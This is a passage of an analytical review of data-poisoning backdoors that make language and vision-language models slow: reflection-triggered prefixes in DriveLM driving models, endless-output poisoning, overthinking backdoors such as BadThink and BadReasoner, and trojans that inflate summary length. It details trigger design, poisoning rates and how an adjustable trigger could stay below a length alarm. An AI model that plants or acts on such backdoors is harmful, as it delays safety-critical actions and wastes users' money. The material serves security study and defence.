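The argument is weak because it assumes the system can catch wrong answers but can't notice late ones. Noticing a late answer is usually easier, since it takes only a clock, while recognising a wrong answer takes independent information about the right one. A system that checks for both might handle delay better than error. Vardanega (2010) claims more cautiously in *Real-time systems* that a correct but late response "may be as bad" as a wrong one, and that its value depends on the application.

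### When lateness is worse, equal or milder

Two inequalities cover the obstacle example. The car avoids the collision after a wrong answer if the check catches the mistake and

answer time + checking time + time to start the fallback < deadline.

It avoids the collision after a late answer if

time limit for waiting + time to start the fallback < deadline.

Suppose the deadline is 1.9 seconds, checking an answer takes 0.3 seconds, and the fallback is to brake, which takes 0.2 seconds to start. The time limit, where there is one, is 1.5 seconds. The outcome depends on the checks as follows.

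| Checks around the model | Wrong answer ("clear") at 1.1 s | Right answer ("brake") at 5.1 s | Worse failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content check only | Braking starts at 1.6 s | Collision at 2.9 s | Late answer |
| No checks | Collision at 2.9 s | Collision at 2.9 s | Equal |
| Time limit only | Collision at 2.9 s | Braking starts at 1.7 s | Wrong answer |
| Both | Braking starts at 1.6 s | Braking starts at 1.7 s | Equal, if the content check never fails |

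Real content checks sometimes fail. If the check catches 70% of wrong answers and there is no check for late ones, wrong answers still lead to a collision 30% of the time, compared with 100% for late answers. With both checks in place, wrong answers still lead to a collision 30% of the time but late answers cause none, so a wrong answer is the worse failure. In this example, lateness is worse only when the system is better at catching wrong answers than late ones.

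The table treats braking as a safe fallback. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Stopping for an obstacle on a quiet street may meet that definition, but stopping on a level crossing may not. Where no safe fallback exists, the system can use a time limit to detect that an answer is late, but it still has no safer action to take.

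The car may also have a faster controller that does not wait for the language model. Leveson and Thomas describe systems in which two controllers act on the same process in parallel, or one can bypass another in an emergency. If an automatic braking system reacts to radar by itself, it can stop the car even if the model's answer is wrong, late or missing. The model's delay might then cause nothing worse than a missed turning. But the fast controller has to recognise the hazard. A radar system might not be able to interpret a police officer's signal to stop, and the car would then still depend on the slower model. Leveson and Thomas also warn that parallel controllers can make wrong assumptions about each other's actions.

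In other situations, a wrong command is far more dangerous than a late one. Inaction is dangerous in the obstacle example, but on an empty, straight road the car is safe if it continues. A wrong command to swerve can create a hazard there at once. If the fault-tolerant time interval is 500 milliseconds, the 0.3-second check and the 0.2-second fallback would use all of it. A correct command to keep going straight would do no harm if it came 4 seconds late, provided the car held its course in the meantime.

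A late answer is also a milder failure than a wrong one when the deadline is soft or there is none. Avižienis and colleagues list "slow service" among the degraded modes that a specification may allow. Someone who asks a parked car to describe its surroundings would probably prefer a right answer after five seconds to a wrong one after one second.

### Harms that do not depend on a deadline

Long outputs also use energy and cost money, and can slow a service for other users. These harms can occur when no deadline exists and nobody is in danger. Avižienis and colleagues separate availability from safety, which is the absence of catastrophic consequences. They suggest judging a failure's severity by the length of the outage for availability, and by whether it could endanger human lives for safety.

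The number of wasted tokens is therefore a poor guide to danger. A customer-service chatbot that writes 8,000 unnecessary tokens for every triggered question could run up a large bill without physically harming anyone. In the driving example, 200 extra tokens would cost very little, but the car travels 56 metres while the model writes them.

The harms can still overlap. Extra computation could drain a drone's battery before it lands, and a slow server becomes a safety problem if ambulance dispatchers rely on it. A defence against danger may also not prevent the other harms. If a controller stops waiting for an answer after 1.5 seconds but does not cancel the request, the model keeps writing and using energy and computing time. On a small on-board computer, this may also delay the next answer.

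## An experiment with irrelevant prefixes in a driving model

The examples so far assumed a driving model that writes 200 irrelevant tokens before its answer. In May 2025, Liu and colleagues showed in their reflection experiment that altered training data can produce such a model. At the main poisoning rate, however, their two models wrote the irrelevant text on fewer than half of the triggered images.

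### The data and the alteration

Liu and colleagues used DriveLM (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023), a public collection of questions and answers about road scenes. Its real-image part is built on recordings from cars with six cameras that together cover all directions. That part has 4,871 frames, each showing one moment from all six cameras, and 4,072 of them are for training. Each frame has 91.4 question-answer pairs on average. The questions cover what is in the scene, what a road user will do next and what the car should do. Many answers are as short as "No", "Going ahead" or "Go straight".

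Liu and colleagues added reflections to the front-camera view in 10% of the training images. They put a funny story or an update notice before the answers for those images and left the original answers unchanged. If they used the whole training set and every question on the chosen frames, they altered about 407 frames and 37,000 answers.

Anyone who read a sample of that data would probably notice the prefixes. An inspector who read answers from 50 randomly chosen frames would have a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one. Sima and colleagues had inspectors check a tenth of each batch of the original dataset before its release, but an attacker who alters a copy afterwards avoids those checks.

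The two models were Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-2B, which has 2 billion weights, and LLaMA-Adapter-7B, which builds on Meta's LLaMA and has 7 billion. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned both with parameter-efficient methods, which train a small set of weights and leave the rest unchanged. An attacker therefore doesn't need the resources to train a large model from scratch.

### Why the training works

The explanation in this part is an analysis of the method and not a finding of the experiment. Fine-tuning on poisoned data uses the same objective as ordinary fine-tuning, which is to predict the next token. For an input x (the images and the question) and a target answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

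loss = − Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T.

The loss is zero if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss over all examples. The formula doesn't reward length or treat poisoned examples differently. The same process teaches the model to open with a story when the input contains a reflection and to answer "brake" when it contains a red light.

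Because the loss is a sum over tokens, long targets weigh more. Suppose a normal answer has 20 tokens and the prefix has 240. In 100 examples, 10 of them poisoned, the poisoned targets contain 2,600 tokens and the clean ones 1,800. A tenth of the examples then supplies 59% of the tokens from which the model learns. (This assumes that the training program sums or averages over all tokens in a batch. If it first averages within each example, the poisoned examples count for only a tenth.)

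However, most of that extra weight falls on tokens that soon become easy to predict. Writing r₁ to r_K for the tokens of the prefix and a for the true answer, the probability of the whole output splits into three factors:

P(prefix, a | x) = P(r₁ | x) × P(r₂, …, r_K | r₁, x) × P(a | prefix, x).

The first factor is the probability that the model starts the prefix at all. The model needs to recognise the reflection at this point, so training in effect ties the backdoor to the first token. The second is the probability that the model continues the prefix. If the same text recurs throughout the poisoned data, the model can reproduce it from memory once started. The third is the probability of the right answer after the prefix. The model still has the images and the question at that point, and it was also trained to answer such questions on the clean examples.

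*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, gives theoretical support for the second factor. It studies text models trained to produce a fixed planted text when a trigger appears. Under certain assumptions, it proves that if somebody adds the first token of the planted text to enough ordinary prompts, the average probability of each later token in that text stays high, even without the trigger. So the trigger is needed to start the text but not to continue it. The paper mainly concerns planted text that is identical every time. A model trained on many different stories would have to learn to tell stories in general, and its output would be less predictable.

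In an attack called TrojVLM, the model writes planted text and then returns to its task. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the model responding to a triggered image with a fixed sentence announcing the attack, followed by a normal description, for instance of a man in a white shirt and black pants. Without the trigger, it behaves much like a clean model. The design is the same as in the reflection attack, except that the planted text is one short sentence and isn't meant to cause delay.

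The idea of a switch also helps to explain why the poisoning rate matters so much. Imagine a model that can't see the reflections at all. The best it can do is to give the first token of the prefix the same probability on every image, namely its frequency in the training data, which is 10%. If the model always picks the likeliest token, it will hardly ever pick that one, and the attack fails although a tenth of the data is poisoned. For the prefix to win, the visual evidence of a reflection has to outweigh the rarity of poisoned examples. By Bayes' rule,

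odds of the prefix = [poisoning rate / (1 − poisoning rate)] × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the model's extracted image features are with a planted reflection than without one. For the odds to exceed 1, the ratio must be above 19 at a poisoning rate of 5%, above 9 at 10% and above 4 at 20%. A faint reflection in one of six images might give a ratio of 6 but not 19. A higher poisoning rate both lowers the ratio needed and gives the model more examples to learn to recognise reflections from, which are two reasons to expect success to rise steeply with the rate.

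### How often the prefix appeared

At 10% poisoning, the attack success rate ranged from 0% to about 46%, depending on the model, the reflected object and the prefix. Liu and colleagues then varied the poisoning rate for LLaMA-Adapter, with these success rates:

| Poisoning rate | Bicycle, story | Bicycle, update notice | Car, story | Car, update notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.87% | 2.87% | 0.68% | 0.68% |
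| 10% | 24.04% | 42.91% | 24.04% | 21.65% |
| 15% | 62.71% | 62.71% | 50.81% | 50.81% |
| 20% | 70.92% | 70.92% | 61.15% | 61.15% |

With the bicycle, quadrupling the number of poisoned images produced about 25 times as many successes. This fits the account that the switch has to overcome the rarity of its trigger, but other explanations could fit too.

Some of these numbers must be wrong. At 5%, 15% and 20%, the two prefixes have the same success rates to two decimal places, and both scores for answer quality match too. Separately trained models would almost never agree so exactly. Perhaps the researchers ran only one prefix at those rates and entered the result twice. With the story at 10%, the bicycle and the car also have the same success rate, 24.04%, and the same value for one of the quality scores. The text of the main results also swaps the two models' figures for the bicycle trigger.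 The upward trend is probably real, since it appears for both objects with different values, but it's unclear which prefix the figures at 5%, 15% and 20% belong to.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the prefix failed to appear on 29% of the images with a bicycle and 39% of those with a car, even at a poisoning rate of 20%. These figures fall short of their conclusion that a high poisoning rate almost guarantees success.

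More poisoning also made the answers slightly worse. With the bicycle trigger, the grade ChatGPT gave the model's answers after comparing them with reference answers fell from 72.30 at 5% poisoning to 69.12 at 20%, and an overall score fell from 57.79 to 55.32. The researchers call this degradation minor. However, when Sima and colleagues gave their own DriveLM model the correct answers to earlier questions as context, its ChatGPT grade rose by only 1.55 points, so a loss of 3 points is not trivial on this dataset. Still, an owner with no clean model for comparison probably wouldn't notice anything wrong.

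Other image backdoors work far more reliably with less poisoned data. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks on general vision-language models, used a poisoning rate of about 1%. Triggers blended over a large area of the image reached success rates of up to 99.9% on one model and 100% on another. Small patches did much worse, with rates between 0% and 37.2% for the weaker methods. Reflections are also blended, but those used by Liu and colleagues may have been less reliable because they altered only one of six camera views, leaving most of the model's input unchanged. A reflected bicycle may also look different from one image to the next.

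Wang and colleagues' driving backdoor, which combines graffiti with a change of language, is a closer comparison because they also used DriveLM and planted a prefix. At 10% poisoning, a conventional blended trigger worked on 95% of triggered inputs for their smaller model and 75% for the larger one. Graffiti alone, which like a reflection could appear on a real street, was weaker. On the smaller model, its success rate was 10% at a poisoning rate of 2.5%, 15% at 5% and 65% at 10%. On the larger model, it reached only 20%. Each percentage is based on only about 20 triggered cases, so the gap between 65% and 20% is about 9 cases. Still, the results suggest that natural-looking visual triggers are hard to plant and that, as with reflections, success can climb quickly once enough of the data is poisoned.

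The attack can still do harm at a success rate below one half, because a reflection usually lasts longer than one frame and the model may get several chances to produce the prefix. At a success rate of 28%, five independent attempts would give about an 81% chance of at least one prefix. Successive frames of the same reflection look alike, so the attempts are not independent and the true chance is probably lower.

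### Other cameras and other objects

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the attack depends on the exact trigger used in training. They trained versions of LLaMA-Adapter with reflections in one camera view at a time. The front view gave the highest success rate for nearly every reflected object, perhaps because it matters most for questions about driving. Reflections of bicycles and motorbikes worked well in all views, but reflections of birds worked less well.

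The backdoor often transferred from the front camera to the rear camera, but rarely from the rear to the front. A model trained on reflections in the front view produced the prefix on 43.11% of images with a reflection in that view and on 37.26% of images with a reflection in the rear view, even though its training data had no rear-view reflections. The researchers suggest that features learned from the front camera are more general.

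The attack also worked across different objects, especially similar ones. A model trained with bicycles responded strongly to motorbikes, and vice versa. Quite different objects sometimes triggered the prefix too, though much less often. Liu and colleagues infer that the models had partly learned to respond to unusual reflections in general, not only to the particular object reflected.

This makes the attack easier, since the attacker doesn't have to reproduce the exact trigger. It also makes accidental activation more likely, since reflections of dashboards, street lamps and other vehicles might set off the prefix too and expose the backdoor early. How often that would happen is unknown, because the reflections in the experiment were digital overlays. A real reflection would move as the car moves, change with the light, and often be out of focus.

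False activations on clean images would expose the backdoor in the same way. In Wang and colleagues' tests with the blended trigger, the smaller model wrote the planted prefix on 1.67% of clean inputs, which matches 3 in 180. A model that answers many questions a minute would then give at least one unexplained long answer every few minutes.

### How much longer the answers were

For the motorbike reflection with the story prefix, LLaMA-Adapter wrote 176.7 words on average on clean images and 228.8 on triggered ones. That is an increase of 29%, or 52.1 words. But the backdoor fired on only 28.05% of the triggered images. If all of the extra length comes from those cases,

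extra words when the prefix appears = 52.1 / 0.2805 ≈ 186.

An answer with the prefix would then have about 362 words, roughly twice the normal length. The prefix would be shorter than 186 words if the reflection also lengthened some of the other answers.

English text has about 1.3 tokens per word, so 186 words are about 240 tokens. The table shows how long generating them would take at the speeds given for NVIDIA's driving models in the section on measurement, and at the 8.5 tokens per second that Sima and colleagues report for their DriveLM model. None of these speeds was measured on the models that Liu and colleagues poisoned.

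| Generation speed | 240 extra tokens (story) | 13 extra tokens (update notice) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 ms per token | 0.4 s | 0.02 s |
| 18 ms per token | 4.3 s | 0.2 s |
| 99 ms per token | 24 s | 1.3 s |
| 8.5 tokens per second | 28 s | 1.5 s |

I included the last column because the update notice, as Liu and colleagues quote it, is only about ten words long. Unless the version in the training data was longer, it would hardly slow a fast model. With the bicycle at 10% poisoning, the notice appeared more often than the story (42.91% against 24.04%). But it would add only about 4 words to the average triggered answer, while the story would add about 45, assuming it again runs to 186 words. The notice is therefore much worse at causing delay, despite its higher success rate.

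The clean answers are also puzzlingly long, averaging 176.7 words in a dataset where many answers are a word or a short sentence. Sima and colleagues' model processed 0.16 frames per second at 8.5 tokens per second, so it could produce at most 53 tokens per frame across all the questions it answered about that frame. Liu and colleagues' average for clean images corresponds to about 230 tokens.

The fine-tuned model may have been wordy, or the count may cover the answers to several questions about one frame. The figures might also be characters rather than words, which would make the normal answer about 30 words long. In that case, the story would add only about 31 words, or 40 tokens, and every delay in the story column above would shrink to about a sixth of its listed value, though the relative increase would stay the same. Until someone repeats the measurement in tokens, the 186 words are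 best treated as a rough estimate that could be several times too high.

### From a longer answer to a late action

Liu and colleagues describe their results as increased inference latency and warn of dangerous delays on the road. Higher latency is a reasonable inference from their word counts, but they did not time the answers. The warning about road delays goes well beyond the experiment, which had no vehicle or driving simulator. The models only answered questions about recorded images.

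Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks that slow down AI systems, say that most studies in the field stop at the same point. They measure how much more work the model does, although the same increase can be harmless in one system and catastrophic in another. According to the survey, the outcome depends on:

- how much of the total response time the slowed stage accounts for, and how much time the system has to spare
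- whether an existing limit or timeout cuts the effect short
- whether delays build up from one step to the next
- whether the slowed stage shares hardware with other tasks
- what the system does when a result is late.

DriveLM shows how much these details could matter. Sima and colleagues' model, DriveLM-Agent, answers a series of questions about what is there, what will happen and what to do. It then turns the result into a described behaviour, such as "going straight, driving slowly", and computes a path. Each stage can receive earlier answers as part of its input. If a backdoor made this kind of system add a prefix to its answers, the same reflection could trigger it at several stages in a row, and the delays would add up. The story would also become part of the input for later questions, and might lead the model to answer them wrongly. Liu and colleagues' finding that answers remained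 mostly correct does not cover this case.

Running the model's stages at different rates could reduce the delay. Sima and colleagues suggest running only the final path-planning stage 20 times per second, as their simulator requires, and the question-answering stages less often. A car built that way could keep steering while the model generated its story, but it would be steering on old information.

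Even without an attack, DriveLM-Agent was too slow for the road. It needed about 6 seconds per frame, and Sima and colleagues tested its planning only against recorded drives. Faster models have appeared since, but the time DriveLM-Agent would take to write a 240-token prefix can't simply be added to the response time of a working car, because a system fast enough to control emergency braking would write the prefix much more quickly.

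An output limit could have an even larger effect. By the estimate above, a triggered response has about 470 tokens, and the first 240 are the story. If the software stopped the model at 200 tokens, the true answer would be missing instead of late. With a limit of 300, the system would get only the beginning of the answer.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two models, one dataset and one kind of trigger, and that they tested no defences. They propose several, including removing reflections from images and watching for unusually long outputs.

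### Related work on driving models

Backdoors in driving models existed before 2025. *Physical Backdoor Attack Can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* describes BadVLMDriver, in which a common object like a red balloon causes the model to choose an unsafe action, such as sudden acceleration. The harm comes from that action rather than from delay. An attacker can place such an object in the real world more easily than they can arrange a reflection in a particular camera.

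No replication of the reflection attack seems to have appeared by October 2026. Wang and colleagues' graffiti study of April 2026 comes closest. It confirms, on the same dataset, that a driving model can learn to add a planted prefix in response to a visual trigger. But they did not test reflections, and they measured how often the prefix appeared, not the delay.

Other researchers have tried to slow video models without poisoning them. Tang et al. (2026), in *VidDoS*, point out two obstacles. Video models combine information from many frames, which tends to filter out a disturbance in any single frame. In a real-time system such as a car, an attacker also has no time to compute a new disturbance for each input, so a practical attack needs one that works on all of them.

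A reflection backdoor might avoid both problems, because the slow computation happens during training and a reflection that stays on the glass for several seconds appears in many frames. But a model that sees a sequence of frames could learn to tell a reflection from a real object by how it moves, which might make the trigger easier to recognise or easier to ignore. Liu and colleagues' experiment on separate moments can't show which.

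## Experiments with text models trained to reason or write at length

The reflection experiment trained driving models to put an unrelated story before a short answer. Researchers have trained text-only models to write without stopping, to reason at length before answering, or to give a long answer when the user asked for a short one. These backdoors fire far more reliably than the reflection backdoor did. A phrase is either in the prompt or not, whereas a driving model has to find a faint reflection in six camera images.

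### Output that does not end

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) described P-DoS in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, which they believed was the first denial-of-service attack on a language model through poisoned training data. A denial-of-service attack overloads a system until it can no longer serve its users.

Simply asking for an enormous output achieves little. Gao and colleagues gave seven models 125 such requests, such as repeating a word 16,000 times or writing a very long novel, and each model's average output stayed below about 2,000 tokens. Some models refused and others stopped early. The researchers suspected that a model rarely writes more than the longest answer in its fine-tuning data. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on nine ordinary examples and one long repetition. The longer they made the repetition,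 the more the model wrote when a user asked it to repeat something, but its answers to other oversized requests did not get longer.

When the repetition in the fine-tuning data filled the whole output limit of 16,384 tokens, GPT-4o averaged 16,384 tokens on 100 test requests, so every output must have reached the limit. It had averaged 489 after fine-tuning on ten ordinary examples. The smaller GPT-4o mini went from 584 to 16,384. The fine-tuning cost less than a dollar, and answers to ordinary questions kept their length and quality. This version hardly counts as a backdoor, because the user has to ask for repetition openly. The model then ignores the requested number of repetitions and keeps going.

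The attack's success depended on the kind of text in the poisoned example. Outputs averaged only 1,433 tokens when that text was a long article instead of a repetition, and 157 tokens when it was source code. Even when three or five of the ten examples were poisoned, articles and code did not cause outputs to run on, while repetition, counting and recursive letter patterns did. This is probably because a repetition has no natural place to stop, whereas an article works towards a conclusion.

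Gao and colleagues also built a version with a hidden trigger, a short reference to a year. This version assumes the attacker controls the whole training process. They poisoned 1% of the training data of four open models with 7 to 13 billion weights each. The table gives the range of the four models' average output lengths on one set of test questions with the trigger added.

| Training on triggered examples | Average output, tokens |
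|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 117–153 |
| Normal answer without the end marker | 107–2,843 |
| Short regular sequence without the end marker | 3,024–9,636 |
| Normal answer without the end marker, plus a penalty on the marker's probability | 13,658–16,384 |

Removing the end marker had almost no effect on three of the four models, presumably because the clean examples still taught them to stop. The regular sequences worked much better. A counting sequence of only about 20 tokens produced nearly the full effect, and a model trained on such sequences could write about 4,000 tokens. So in this attack, the length of the training text doesn't limit the length of the output.

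With the penalty on the end marker, poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough to make every triggered output from one model reach the length limit. Poisoning 10% also lengthened the same model's ordinary answers from 133 to 392 tokens, which would have made an owner suspicious.

In the penalty version, each poisoned training example begins with the correct answer, while the regular sequences contain no answer. If the model learned to answer first, a system that reads the output as it arrives could act on the first few words and ignore the rest. A system that waits for the end would wait about five and a half minutes at the earlier example's 20 ms per token. Gao and colleagues did not report how often the triggered outputs contained the right answer.

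They also poisoned agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs or using websites. The trigger made these agents write a program that loops forever, tell the computer to pause for more than a day, or keep trying to buy a product whose purchase button is broken. The attack worked in 90 to 100% of triggered cases at the main poisoning rates, which were 1% for the programming agents and 20% for the others. A command to pause is a few tokens long, so counting output tokens would not reveal the delay.

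Gao and colleagues warn that a robot could get stuck repeating actions and that a car might not react in time. They tested no robots or cars, and for the language models they reported output length in tokens rather than time in seconds.

A year later, *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) applied endless-output attacks to models that reason before they answer. The attackers plant a backdoor in an openly available model. When the backdoor is triggered, the model keeps postponing its conclusion until it reaches the length limit, so the user never gets a final answer.

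### Longer reasoning before the same answer

Models normally reason at length on hard problems, so extra text is less noticeable there than in a short reply. Streaming the output doesn't prevent the delay, because the answer still comes last.

*BadThink*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, puts a long passage R in front of the original reasoning r, so that a poisoned training example reads

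R, then r, then the correct answer.

This is the same arrangement as in the driving experiment, except that R is supposed to look like thinking about the problem. A second language model drafts candidates for R, scores them, and uses the best ones as models for new drafts. The score is

S(R) = λ₁ × coherence(R) + λ₂ × fluency(R), with λ₁ + λ₂ = 1,

and R must also exceed a minimum length. Coherence is the average similarity between R and the reasoning in the clean examples. Fluency measures grammar and readability. R is not allowed to contribute any actual step towards the solution, and the same passage has to suit every problem, so it can only contain general remarks. The trigger is a polite instruction to reason carefully, phrased in such unusual words that few users would type it by accident.

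The researchers tested six models on two sets of mathematics problems, the difficult MATH-500 and the easier GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems. These are the results with the longer of two versions of the passage:

| Model | MATH-500: reasoning length | MATH-500: accuracy change | GSM8K: reasoning length | GSM8K: accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | ×17.58 | −37.06% | ×62.58 | −81.73% |
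| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | ×14.88 | −8.37% | ×63.85 | −5.33% |
| OpenR1, 7B | ×10.73 | −9.09% | ×51.26 | −26.67% |
| Light-R1, 7B | ×16.44 | −23.08% | ×57.40 | −85.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 14B | ×17.12 | 0% | ×54.79 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 32B | ×12.14 | −7.69% | ×59.55 | 0% |

("B" stands for billions of weights.) With the shorter passage, reasoning became 7 to 12 times as long on MATH-500 and 30 to 40 times as long on GSM8K. Counting both passages and both problem sets, the attack succeeded on every triggered input in 23 of the 24 combinations, and on 95% in the other. (As before, success means more than twice the clean median length.)

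*BadThink* attributes the larger increase on GSM8K to shorter, less structured questions that invite more open-ended reasoning. Another, simpler explanation is that adding a passage of fixed length raises the ratio more when the normal reasoning is short. A 10,000-token passage, for example, would make 600 tokens of reasoning almost 18 times as long and 160 tokens more than 60 times as long.

The paper's claim that the attack leaves answers intact holds fairly well for the two largest models but fails badly for some smaller ones. With the trigger, accuracy on GSM8K fell by more than 80% for the 1.5B model and Light-R1. The researchers say these deviations don't harm the attack, and they suspect that very long text overloads small models. Some outputs may also have reached a length limit before the answer. Either way, the user gets a wrong or missing answer after a long wait, and an accuracy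 test that includes the trigger would expose the backdoor.

These percentages probably rest on small samples, since many match simple fractions, such as 7.69% (one in 13) and 85.71% (six in seven). It is also unclear whether they are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. The main tables give a single figure per setting and do not show how much results vary between training runs.

The length of the passage is uncertain too. *BadThink* gives the two minimum lengths as 20,000 and 40,000 words, but in its example the reasoning grows from 310 to 10,038 tokens. A 40,000-word passage would have more than 50,000 tokens. The actual unit may have been characters, since 40,000 characters of English make about 10,000 tokens.

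For one of the 14B experiments, *BadThink* does show the spread over 50 samples. It compares its backdoor with OverThink, an attack by Kumar and colleagues that hides a decoy puzzle in the prompt of an unaltered model. The decoy pushed only 20% of runs past that threshold, compared with the 94% given earlier for the backdoor, and *BadThink* reports that nearly all the decoy runs stayed below 3,000 tokens. At least on this model, planting the behaviour in training made it much more reliable.

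#### Repetition instead of a plausible passage

The researchers also tried a cruder kind of poisoned example, which repeats the original reasoning several times with phrases in between that announce another check. On the 7B DeepSeek model, this produced a sudden jump:

| Repetitions in the training examples | MATH-500: reasoning length | GSM8K: reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ×1.73 | ×5.83 |
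| 6 | ×2.82 | ×8.43 |
| 9 | ×36.89 | ×141.25 |
| 12 | ×46.04 | ×203.60 |

Nine copies of a text and some linking phrases would make the output about ten times as long, but the increases were 37 and 141 times, so the model had probably fallen into a loop and continued well past the number of repetitions in its training examples. P-DoS showed the same runaway growth with regular sequences, and LoopLLM, described earlier, exploits it without any poisoning.

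With 9 or 12 repetitions, accuracy on triggered inputs fell by 12 to 29%. The longer plausible passage lowered the same model's accuracy by only 5 to 8%, but the shorter one lowered it by 14 to 27%, so the advantage in accuracy is less clear than the researchers suggest. The plausible passage was harder to recognise by its style. A classifier that used features such as vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation distinguished altered from clean reasoning 67% of the time, compared with 89% for the repetitions and 50% for guessing. Checking total length would presumably have separated most of the altered reasoning from the clean reasoning immediately.

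#### How much poisoned data it takes

Varying the poisoning rate between 10, 20, 30 and 40% made almost no difference. All triggered runs exceeded the threshold at every rate, on both the 7B and the 32B model. The 7B model's reasoning on MATH-500 became 17.3 times as long at 10% and 17.1 times as long at 40%. For the 32B model, the factor rose from 10.1 at 10% to 12.1 at 30%, then fell to 10.4 at 40%, although *BadThink* describes a steady rise with the poisoning rate.

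In the reflection experiment, by contrast, success depended heavily on the poisoning rate. The odds formula in the previous section explains the difference. An unusual phrase that never occurs in clean examples has a likelihood ratio far above the one required, so more poisoning has no further effect. The attack must begin to fail at some rate below 10%, but the researchers didn't test rates that low.

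### Reasoning whose length the attacker can adjust

*BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025) came out in July 2025, four months before the first version of *BadThink*, which describes a similar attack and claims to be the first backdoor to cause overthinking. In *BadReasoner*, the attacker controls how much longer the reasoning becomes by repeating a trigger word or phrase. In the training data, a trigger that appears once is paired with one redundant step after the correct reasoning, and a trigger that appears twice is paired with two. Another language model writes these steps, which might check the result again or solve the problem another way. The final answer stays correct.

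Yi and colleagues fine-tuned five reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Each training set had 100 clean examples and 100 at each of two trigger strengths, so two thirds of it was poisoned. In a separate test, about 20 examples per strength were enough for the model to distinguish the two. Across the models and three sets of problems, strength 1 made outputs roughly two to four times as long as those of a cleanly fine-tuned model, and strength 2 roughly three to five times. On GSM8K, the poisoned 7B model averaged 135 tokens without the trigger, 315 at strength 1 and 458 at strength 2. Models trained on strengths 1 to 3 produced even longer outputs at strength 4, so they had learned something more general than a separate response to each trigger.

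An adjustable trigger lets an attacker stay below an alarm. If an owner investigates only outputs more than three times the usual length, the 7B model's average output would escape investigation at strength 1 (2.3 times the usual length) but not at strength 2 (3.4 times). If there is a deadline, the attacker could use the smallest strength that makes the answer late. At 20 ms per token, strength 1 adds 3.6 seconds and strength 2 adds 6.5 seconds. The control is coarse, however, because these are averages over 100 problems and the paper gives no spread.

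The "redundant" steps were often useful. On MATH-500, the poisoned 7B model answered 45% of questions correctly without the trigger and 64% with the trigger at strength 2. The other four models gained 24 to 30 percentage points. Yi and colleagues suggest that the models benefited from the extra reasoning, as reasoning models often do.

The unusually short baseline may have made the gain larger. The researchers describe reasoning models as writing thousands of tokens, but their clean training examples mostly had fewer than 500, and the fine-tuned models averaged about 250 on MATH-500. Even the longest triggered average, 898 tokens, is short for a reasoning model. The training may have taught the models to stop too early, in which case the backdoor partly reversed that effect. Whether the extra reasoning counts as waste depends on how soon someone needs the answer.

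### A long answer to a request for a short one

In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (October 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues train models to write long summaries when the user wants short ones. The extra text is relevant and, as far as the tests show, true. Their argument is financial. Providers often charge about five times as much for an output token as for an input token, so a wordy model costs its users more and may drive them away. The paper makes no claim of physical danger.

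Each document appears twice in the clean training data, once with a request to summarise it "tersely" and a short summary, and once with a request to summarise it "verbosely" and a long one. The attacker takes 2% of the terse examples, adds a trigger to the request and replaces the short summary with the long one. The researchers used two neutral triggers, a single adverb and a short phrase containing it. The attacker needs to control only a small part of the data and doesn't need access to the model.

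One of the two datasets, Multi-LexSum, contains summaries of civil-rights lawsuits. It has 1,129 suitable training cases, so 2% is about 23 poisoned examples, far fewer than the roughly 37,000 altered answers estimated for the driving experiment. One reason so few are needed may be that the model already learns to write long summaries from the 1,129 clean verbose examples, and only has to learn from the poisoned ones when to write one.

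To measure the effect, Li and colleagues define

inflation rate = 100% × (average output tokens with the trigger) / (average output tokens for the terse request),

with both averages from the same model. A rate of 100% means that the trigger changes nothing. They fine-tuned four models, with 0.6 and 8 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and 1 and 12 billion from Google's Gemma 3 family, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. Averaged over 200 test documents, the inflation rates were:

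| Dataset | Clean models | Poisoned models |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-LexSum | below 107% | 618–727% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news articles) | below 107% | 164–229% |

Outputs on Multi-LexSum became 6.2 to 7.3 times as long, and the smallest model was about as vulnerable as the largest. The standard deviation across seeds was 25 to 55 percentage points, so the effect did not depend on one unusual training run.

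The experiment includes all four sets of runs recommended earlier for a sound measurement. Given the ordinary terse request, poisoned models wrote 95 to 112% as much as clean ones, a difference an owner would hardly notice.

#### What sets the length

The long summaries in the training data largely determine how far the output grows. On Multi-LexSum, the short reference summaries average 30 tokens and the long ones 157, a ratio of 5.2. On CNN/DailyMail, the averages are 65 and 200, a ratio of 3.1. The models learn to write a complete summary of a certain length and then stop. The trigger has about the same effect as openly asking for a longer summary. Clean models from the Multi-LexSum experiment wrote 5.5 to 8.3 times as much as usual when the request contained words like "expanded" or "exhaustive".

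The inflation on CNN/DailyMail stayed below the ratio of the reference lengths, and the average alone doesn't show why. The observed averages could result from 31 to 62% of triggered outputs having the full long length while the rest stayed short, or from all of them being moderately longer. An output cap of 256 tokens may also have cut some summaries short. These possibilities would have different effects on a system with a deadline.

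#### Quality and what it leaves out

A language model from another family graded the summaries from 1 to 5. For the 0.6B Qwen model on Multi-LexSum with the single-adverb trigger, triggered summaries scored 3.88 for relevance and 4.36 for agreement with the source document, compared with 3.91 and 4.34 when the user asked for a long version and 3.63 and 4.26 for the ordinary terse request. Triggered summaries also scored above the terse ones on both measures for the other models and the news dataset, so the models were not padding their output with invented facts.

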